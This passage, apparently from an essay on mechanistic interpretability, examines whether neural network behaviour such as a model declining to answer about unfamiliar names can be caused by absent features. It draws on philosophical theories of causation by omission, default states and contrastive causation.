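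Hesse and colleagues tested more directly whether absences affect predictions. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least near the image's border. This changed the predicted class for 84 per cent of images, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal, so they repeated the test without letting any neuron's activation rise above its value on the original image. The prediction then changed for 8.2 per cent of images, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches.

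The 4.7-percentage-point difference is the cleanest evidence that these classifications depend on something being missing. It is much smaller than the first comparison suggests, but it is probably an underestimate because it uses one channel per image.

Encoded absences also have practical effects. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a colourful patch. A common remedy is to penalise the patch's effect on the "benign" output, but the network trained this way still used the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers put the patches on the malignant cases instead, it classified only 17 per cent of them correctly. Penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output too raised this to 43 per cent.

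Their definition has the same weakness as the ReLU unit's zero, because both depend on the choice of direction. They warn that it can mislead for neurons followed by tanh or leaky ReLU, which passes on negative values at a reduced scale. Such a neuron may represent a concept with negative values and its absence with positive ones, or the reverse. For a direction $d$ in activation space, the result always depends on the sign, because inserting a concept that lowers the projection on $d$ raises the projection on $-d$.

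With ordinary ReLU units, the side on which a unit is active normally determines its sign, but the identity given at the start can reverse it. The original running example has a unit $\max(0, t)$ that encodes the presence of a known name, while the flipped version has a unit $\max(0, -t)$ that encodes its absence. Raising $t$ from −0.8 to 0.5 lowers the flipped unit's output from 0.8 to 0. In both networks, however, the same change lowers the output of the "decline" unit from 1 to 0.

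## Is causation by absence an artefact of description?

We can describe the same refusal as the effect of a missing feature or as the effect of an active one. Reversing the sign of the "known name" direction turns "there was no known-name signal" into "there was an unknown-name signal", and nothing in the network changes. This suggests that causation by absence is an artefact, something that comes from our description and not from the network. The argument has two premises:

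1. Whether a feature is absent depends on the threshold, the reference level, the sign convention and the dictionary.
2. What causes what in a network does not depend on any of these.
3. So no causation by absence is a fact about the network.

Whether a latent is absent depends on the description, and most explanations of this kind cite latents. But some absences don't depend on the description. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero on some inputs whichever dictionary anyone trains, and a question about Michael Batkin contains no famous name however we describe the network that processes it. So the argument can show at most that nothing is caused by the absence of a latent or a projection.

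Causation doesn't depend on the description when the causes are whole activation vectors, but it does when they are named variables. In the earlier "famous athlete" example, whether the refusal happened because the latent was off depended on what else the intervention left unchanged.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, make much the same distinction. They think that once we choose suitable variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations for how those variables respond to interventions. They treat the question of which particular event caused which as separate, and call it actual causation. In a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they describe actual causation as "partly objective and partly value-laden".

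The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the argument than for causation by absence, because claims about active features also depend on a choice of variables. For example, the explanation of how Claude arrives at Austin cites a Texas feature, which another dictionary might lack. If we rejected every causal claim that depends on such a choice, we would also have to reject this explanation and most of mechanistic interpretability.

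Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Which of two doors is on the left depends on where we stand, but whether opening a particular door lets in a draught doesn't. Opening the left-hand door can still let in a draught, even though "left-hand" is a relative label. In the running example, the "decline" unit outputs 1 rather than 0 because $t$ is 0 rather than 0.5. That dependence holds in any description that can express both states, but whether we call $t = 0$ an absence varies.

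So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the label "by absence" is relative while the dependence is not. This does not settle the question, because in several theories of causation it makes a difference whether the cause is an absence.

### Theories that accept absences as causes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea of counterfactual theories is that we can explain causal claims through conditionals of the form "if the one event had not occurred, the other would not have occurred". These theories easily allow absences to be causes. If the neighbour had watered the flowers, they would not have died, so the neighbour's failure to water them caused their death.

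The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, defended the result in his essay *Void and Object*. He imagined someone thrown into a void, who would soon die because of what was missing, such as air. Lewis conceded that an absence is nothing, so it can't stand in a causal relation. He concluded that causation isn't always a relation between two things, and that the dependence is what matters. This worry hardly arises in a neural network, because a unit that is off still has a value, zero, which a later unit multiplies by a weight like any other number.

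Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) that absences are part of the most ordinary cases of causation. Pulling a trigger fires a gun by removing the catch that holds back a spring. The finger passes nothing on to the bullet, and the spring moves because the catch is gone. Anyone who denies that absences can cause things has to deny that pulling triggers causes shots. The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar structure. The standing input to the "can't answer" features corresponds to the spring, and the known-name features correspond to the catch.

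In later work, Schaffer treated causal claims as contrastive. On this view, "the gardener's not watering the flowers" refers to whatever the gardener actually did, such as taking a nap. The cause is therefore an ordinary event, and it is described as an absence only because it is contrasted with watering.

All of these accounts have to deal with too many causes. If the flowers died because one neighbour failed to water them, they also died because everyone else failed to. The problem is larger in neural networks, because nearly all latents are off on any token, and many of them would each change the output if switched on strongly enough.

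### Theories that reject or demote them

On Phil Dowe's theory, causation needs a physical process that carries a conserved quantity, such as energy, from cause to effect. An absence carries nothing, so it can only "quasi-cause" an effect. The absence of A quasi-causes B if something else, C, caused B, and A would have prevented B by interacting with C had it occurred. The refusal of an unknown name meets this definition, since the standing input causes the "decline" unit to fire and an active "known name" signal would have cancelled that input.

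Ned Hall split causation into two relations, dependence and production. Absences can stand in the first, but they don't produce anything, since production is one event bringing about another through a connected series of events. Helen Beebee went further and denied that absences are ever causes. She argued that we can't count the neighbour who neglected to water the flowers as a cause, and leave out everyone else who didn't water them, without appealing to norms about what people ought to do, and that such norms have no place in a theory of causation. Absences can still appear in explanations, because "nobody watered them" is information about how the flowers came to die.

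These theories need a real difference between presence and absence, and the right one is hard to find in a network. Taken literally, Dowe's physical criterion applies to the chip, where circuits represent zero with electrical states just as they do 0.8, so a silent unit isn't a physical absence. Production could instead mean a nonzero contribution to a later unit, which is what attribution graphs record. Those graphs describe production in Hall's sense, while the comparison of the Jordan and Batkin prompts measures dependence.

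If production is defined numerically in this way, the result again depends on the label or the coordinates. Flipping the sign does not change the contribution to the linear reader at $t = -0.8$, since "known name" at −0.8 and "unknown name" at 0.8 both contribute 1.6. But the refusal of an unknown athlete involves an absence in the original axes and two active producers when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees.

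### The same equations, different verdicts

One reason to think that causation needs more than dependence comes from pairs of cases that have the same equations. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would be enough to start a fire. Let $L$, $M$ and $F$ be 1 if there is lightning, a match and a fire. Then

$$F = \max(L, M),$$

and all three variables are 1. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this with a story in which an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Now let $L = 1$ mean that the assassin does *not* add poison, $M = 1$ that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $F = 1$ that the victim survives. The equation is the same, and all three variables are again 1.

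It seems right to call the match a cause of the fire, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison to neutralise. A theory that uses only the equations has to treat the match and the antidote alike. Halpern and Pearl's influential definition, for example, counts an event as a cause if the effect depends on it under some permitted change to the other variables. The fire depends on the match if we take away the lightning, and the survival depends on the antidote if we add the poison, so the definition counts both as causes.

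The two stories share an equation only because the value 1 stands for an absence in one of them. The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a hypothetical "decline" unit fires when an "unfamiliar name" latent $U$ is on, unless a latent $V$ for "the answer is in the prompt" is also on. On a question about a famous person whose prompt contains the answer, $U$ is 0, $V$ is 1 and the model answers. Here $V$ looks like the antidote, because there was no urge to refuse for it to suppress. A second researcher has a "familiar name" latent $G = 1 - U$ instead. Writing $N = 1$ for "the model answers", we get

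$$N = \max(G, V),$$

with both latents on. Now $V$ looks like the match, one of two causes that were each enough. The two researchers disagree about whether $V$ caused the answer, even though they agree about every possible intervention.

Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018) describes a more complex pair of networks of idealised neurons. In one, a neuron fires, which makes a second neuron fire and silences a backup that would otherwise have made it fire. The other resembles the case of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, jumps aside and survives. The boulder created both the threat and the warning that let him escape it. After some relabelling of "fires" and "doesn't fire", the two networks have identical equations and values. Yet the first neuron caused the second to fire, whereas the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous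 Effects* (2024) uses the boulder story to warn interpretability researchers that they can find that B depends on A and C depends on B, although C doesn't depend on A.

### Default and deviant states

*Structural Equations and Causation* (Hall, 2007) and *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) respond by adding a default state for each variable to the equations. The default is the state that needs no special explanation, and any other state is deviant. Adding poison is deviant and leaving it out is default, whichever we label 1, so the fire and the coffee no longer have the same description.

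Hitchcock's rule is that dependence is enough for causation if the chain of variables between the two events is self-contained. Roughly, a chain is self-contained if a variable in it takes its default state whenever the earlier variables do, with everything outside the chain left as it is. Whether the rule covers our refusal depends on the default state of the "decline" unit. If the unit is silent by default, the chain isn't self-contained, because the unit fires when "known name" is off, which is the default for "known name". The rule then doesn't apply. If the "decline" unit fires by default, the chain is self-contained and the absence of "known name" caused the refusal.

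Halpern and Hitchcock replace the two states with a ranking of whole situations by how normal they are. To show that one event caused another, we have to point to an alternative situation, called a witness, in which the first event is changed and the second doesn't happen. The witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. For the antidote, the witness is a coffee with poison and no antidote, while the actual coffee had antidote and no poison. Each has one unusual ingredient, and the two can't be compared in the ranking, so the witness doesn't count and the antidote is not a cause.

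This also explains why people disagree about the flowers. With $H = 1$ for hot weather, $W = 1$ for watering and $D = 1$ if the flowers die, the equation is

$$D = H \times (1 - W).$$

Philosophers who disagree about whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause could all agree on the equation. If we rank not watering as more normal than watering, the witness for the failure is less normal than the actual situation, and the failure is not a cause. This matches the views of Beebee and the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who both reject causation by omission. If watering is as normal as not watering but cool weather is more normal still, the failure is a cause but the heat is a better one, which is roughly Dowe's and Hall's position. If the witnesses for the failure and the heat are equally normal, both are full causes, as Lewis and Schaffer think. Sarah McGrath argued that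 the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers, and a promise to do so would make watering the more normal option.

Experiments suggest that people do judge this way. In a story by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, which leaves none for an urgent message. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated "Professor Smith caused the problem" 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. A later study found a smaller difference. In a version of the story where professors could also take pens, the professor's average was lower than the assistant's.

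### Replies that keep norms out

McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* gives three reasons to resist default states. First, there are many kinds of norm, including moral rules, conventions and statistical regularities, and nobody has said how to combine them. Second, if a departmental rule about pens helps to determine what caused what, causation is no longer independent of us. Third, as Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017) argues, an account that builds norms into causation is psychologically implausible. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also rejects the arguments for adding a normality ranking to a causal model's equations.

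Blanchard and Schaffer think the fault lies with the model of the coffee. According to McDonald, they require a model to include enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock show in a footnote how an extra variable can help. Let $A = 1$ if the assassin adds poison, $B = 1$ if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $P = 1$ if the antidote neutralises any poison. Then

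$$P = A \times B, \qquad F = \max(1 - A,\ P).$$

The victim's survival depends on the antidote only if we imagine that there was poison. But the Halpern–Pearl definition also requires us to check what happens when we set $A$ to 1 and keep $P$ at its actual value of 0. The victim then dies even with the antidote in the coffee, so the definition doesn't permit this change and the antidote is not a cause, even without a ranking of situations.

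Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* considers how this bears on people who disagree about a cause. The claim that they reason from one shared model and differ only in their defaults seems vulnerable to the reply that we should adjust the model instead.

McDonald objects that Blanchard and Schaffer don't say which structure is essential. She proposes a more definite rule: a model must include any variable that partly mediates between a cause and its effect. Her rule suits neural networks better than coffee, because a researcher can look inside a network for such variables. If the network has a separate unit that fires only when the name is unfamiliar *and* the answer is in the prompt, that unit belongs in the model, and its inactivity on a famous name shows that $V$ had nothing to suppress. If $V$ just subtracts from the "decline" unit, there is no such unit to include, and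 the researchers with the "familiar" and "unfamiliar" latents would still have to choose between their verdicts some other way.

### A theory that doesn't vary with the model

Adding a variable changed the verdict about the antidote, and Gallow finds this kind of sensitivity in all the main theories that use equations. He wants a theory whose verdicts stay the same when we remove an inessential variable, and he published a finished version of one in 2021.

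A variable is inessential if removing it leaves a correct model. One example is a link in a simple chain, with one parent and at most one child, where the parent doesn't also act on the child directly. In the relay circuit described earlier, "known name" acts on "unfamiliar name", which alone acts on "decline". The middle variable is inessential, so a model-invariant theory must give the same answer to "did the absence of 'known name' cause the refusal?" whether or not the model includes it. In the mixed circuit, "known name" also acts on "decline" directly, so the middle variable is essential and leaving it out can change the answer. The guarantee for inessential variables is useful in interpretability because researchers never include every variable.

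Gallow's theory starts from production, which he defines as an uninterrupted process in which every variable has a deviant value. He then weakens this condition until the verdicts are invariant, so production is sufficient for causation but not necessary. His theory still needs default states. For his idealised neurons, he assumes that silence is the default and firing is deviant, and he says that any theory using this distinction is incomplete without an independent account of which states are default and which are deviant. In *How to trace a causal process* (2023), the rules for tracing a process again depend on a prior distinction between default and deviant.

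Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call this theory the strongest competitor to their own. The theory solves only part of our problem. Its causal claims still hold when variables are removed, but they can change when the variables are replaced with others, as when we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, or when we choose a different default.

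### What would be normal for a network?

If causation by absence depends on default states, we need to know a feature's default state. Frequency seems a natural guide, but it depends on the set of inputs. Sparse latents are off on almost every token, so their default state would be off, though a different set of inputs can change that result.

The refusal has the same equation as the flowers example. Let $S = 1$ if the standing input to the "decline" unit is on and $K = 1$ if the "known name" latent is on. The unit fires when $S \times (1 - K) = 1$. For an unknown name, $S = 1$ and $K = 0$, so the unit fires. The table applies Halpern and Hitchcock's rule to this case under three rankings.

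| Inputs that define "normal" | Normal values | Did the absence of "known name" cause the refusal? | Did the standing input cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats about celebrities | $S = 1$, $K = 1$ | Yes | No |
| All chats | $S = 1$, $K = 0$ | No | No |
| All text, mostly outside chats | $S = 0$, $K = 0$ | No | Yes |

The network and the prompt are the same in every row. In the middle row, the refusal has no cause, because everything about it is normal and any alternative would be less normal. Halpern and Hitchcock report that a referee raised a similar worry, that on their account a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. They reply that the equations represent causes of that sort and treat all causes equally, while actual causation is meant to be selective.

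Frequency is also a weak basis for choosing the default state, because the sparsity penalty favours latents for the rarer of two states. If we call "off" the default because it is common, we learn about the training penalty rather than about the network.

The mean is another statistical candidate, and it can differ from the most common value. Suppose that $t$ is 0 for six names out of ten and 1 for the other four. The most common value is 0, and the "decline" unit outputs 1 there. The mean is 0.4, where the unit outputs 0.2. Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normal" in the descriptive sense can refer to either the mean or the most common value.

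Mueller says that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled replacement value, except for units whose default is zero, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This is reasonable advice for ablation, but it doesn't show that the feature is absent by default, because the activation vector may still have a nonzero projection on the latent's direction when the latent is zero.

Another idea of a default comes from physics, where a body keeps moving uniformly unless something acts on it. Halpern and Hitchcock trace the general idea that a default is what an undisturbed system does to several philosophers, including Maudlin (2004), who thinks counterfactual dependence is the wrong basis for a theory of causation. The equivalent for a unit might be its output when all its inputs are zero. A great advantage of this definition is that the weights determine the default, without any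 dataset. In the running example, the "decline" unit fires by default, because the standing 1 is a constant. But in Claude the standing input comes from other features, which are active on almost any chat prompt. With every input at zero, the "can't answer" features would presumably be inactive. Lindsey and colleagues call refusal the default because of what happens in chats, but the default of an undisturbed unit might be the opposite. Units that take their input from the residual stream have a further problem, since a vector of zeros may never occur there on any prompt.

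Some philosophers instead treat a system's initial state as its default. This doesn't help with a single pass through a network, because a unit has no earlier value for the same token.

Finally, there are norms of proper functioning, as when we say that a heart is supposed to pump blood. These norms give a sensible result in one kind of case. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a question about Michael Jordan because its "known name" features failed to activate. Their silence is deviant because they should have been active, so it is natural to call it the cause. Now suppose the model correctly refuses a question about Batkin, with the same features silent and the same numbers downstream. Their silence is now proper, like the inaction of a neighbour who never promised to water the plants. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we use claims of actual causation to pick out what to correct, and a developer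 debugging the model would want exactly this distinction, but the norm comes from the developer rather than the network.

None of these candidates is arbitrary, since each answers a reasonable question. But their answers differ, and all except the undisturbed state depend on something outside the network.

### Artefact, fact or contrast

The case for calling causation by absence an artefact of description is strongest for sign flips. No intervention could distinguish "known name is at −0.8" from "unknown name is at 0.8", because they are two names for one state. If no possible experiment on the network can detect a difference, it is hard to believe the difference is in the network. Halpern and Hitchcock give a human example in which an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, which we could call an act or the absence of breathing.

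But most disputes about absent features aren't like that. "The known-name signal was missing" and "an unfamiliar-name signal was present" can be rival hypotheses about separate directions. They seem to be in Gemma, where the weight edit described earlier helped to distinguish them. Treating all talk of absence as a matter of wording would mean dismissing that result.

A realist can use such experiments to define absence without labels. The table gives the "decline" unit's output for an unknown name after two interventions on the connection between it and another unit. In the first circuit, the other unit is a silent "known name" unit and the connection has a weight of −2. In the second, the other unit is an active "unfamiliar name" unit and the connection has a weight of 1, as in the relay circuit.

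| Unit that "decline" depends on | No intervention | Connection removed | Unit's value changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known name", silent | 1 | 1 | 0 (raised to 0.5) |
| "Unfamiliar name", active | 1 | 0 | 0 (set to 0) |

Changing either unit's value would stop the refusal, but only the active unit's connection contributes to it. We could therefore say that an effect is caused by absence if it depends on a unit's value but would survive the removal of the unit's connection. Rescaling or renaming the unit doesn't change the result. Schaffer's example of the trigger and spring gives this definition some support, since causes that work by removing an obstacle are no less causes than others.

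The definition needs a unit with its own stored weight. When a feature is a direction in the residual stream, the part of a reader's weights that belongs to it depends on the other directions in the dictionary. For an unknown athlete, removing the "known name" part of the weights changes nothing, but removing the part for either of the turned axes changes the result. Units with smooth activation functions also almost never output exactly zero. This kind of realism therefore works for ReLU neurons and, within a tolerance, for the inactive parts of a weight decomposition, but not for most of the features researchers discuss.

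The remaining option is to state the contrast and stop asking whether the cause was really an absence. The claim that the unit's output was 1 rather than 0 because $t$ was 0 rather than 0.5 is true under any relabelling, and it yields a testable prediction. In her dissertation, *Actual Causation*, McDonald reaches a relativist view of causation by asking when a causal model is suitable for answering such questions.

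Chaining causal claims together can fail when their contrasts don't match. Gallow gives the example of a man whose right hand a dog has bitten, so that he hails a taxi with his left. The taxi stopped because he hailed it with his left hand rather than not at all, and he used his left hand rather than his right because of the bite, but the bite didn't make the taxi stop. The same mismatch occurs at $t = 0.3$, where the "decline" unit outputs 0.4. Suppose the model apologises whenever that output is above zero. The output is 0.4 rather than 1 because $t$ is 0.3 rather than 0, and the model apologises because the output is 0.4 rather than 0. But it didn't apologise because $t$ was 0.3 rather than 0, since it would also have apologised at $t = 0$. It apologised because $t$ was 0.3 rather than 0.5.

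The most serious objection to relying on contrasts is that nearly any silent latent has some value large enough to change the output. If any contrast were allowed, tens of thousands of absences would count as causes of each token, which is the problem of the other neighbours again. A sensible restriction is to allow only values that the feature takes on comparable inputs. This excludes units that are off on every input, like the dormant one in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. It makes the claim relative to a set of comparison inputs, but the researcher can state that set and others can check it.

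The restriction also limits what the Batkin experiment can support. The relevant comparison is the value the "known answer" features have when the question is about Michael Jordan, but Lindsey and colleagues raised the features far above their natural values. It is unknown whether the model would have answered with the features at that lower value.
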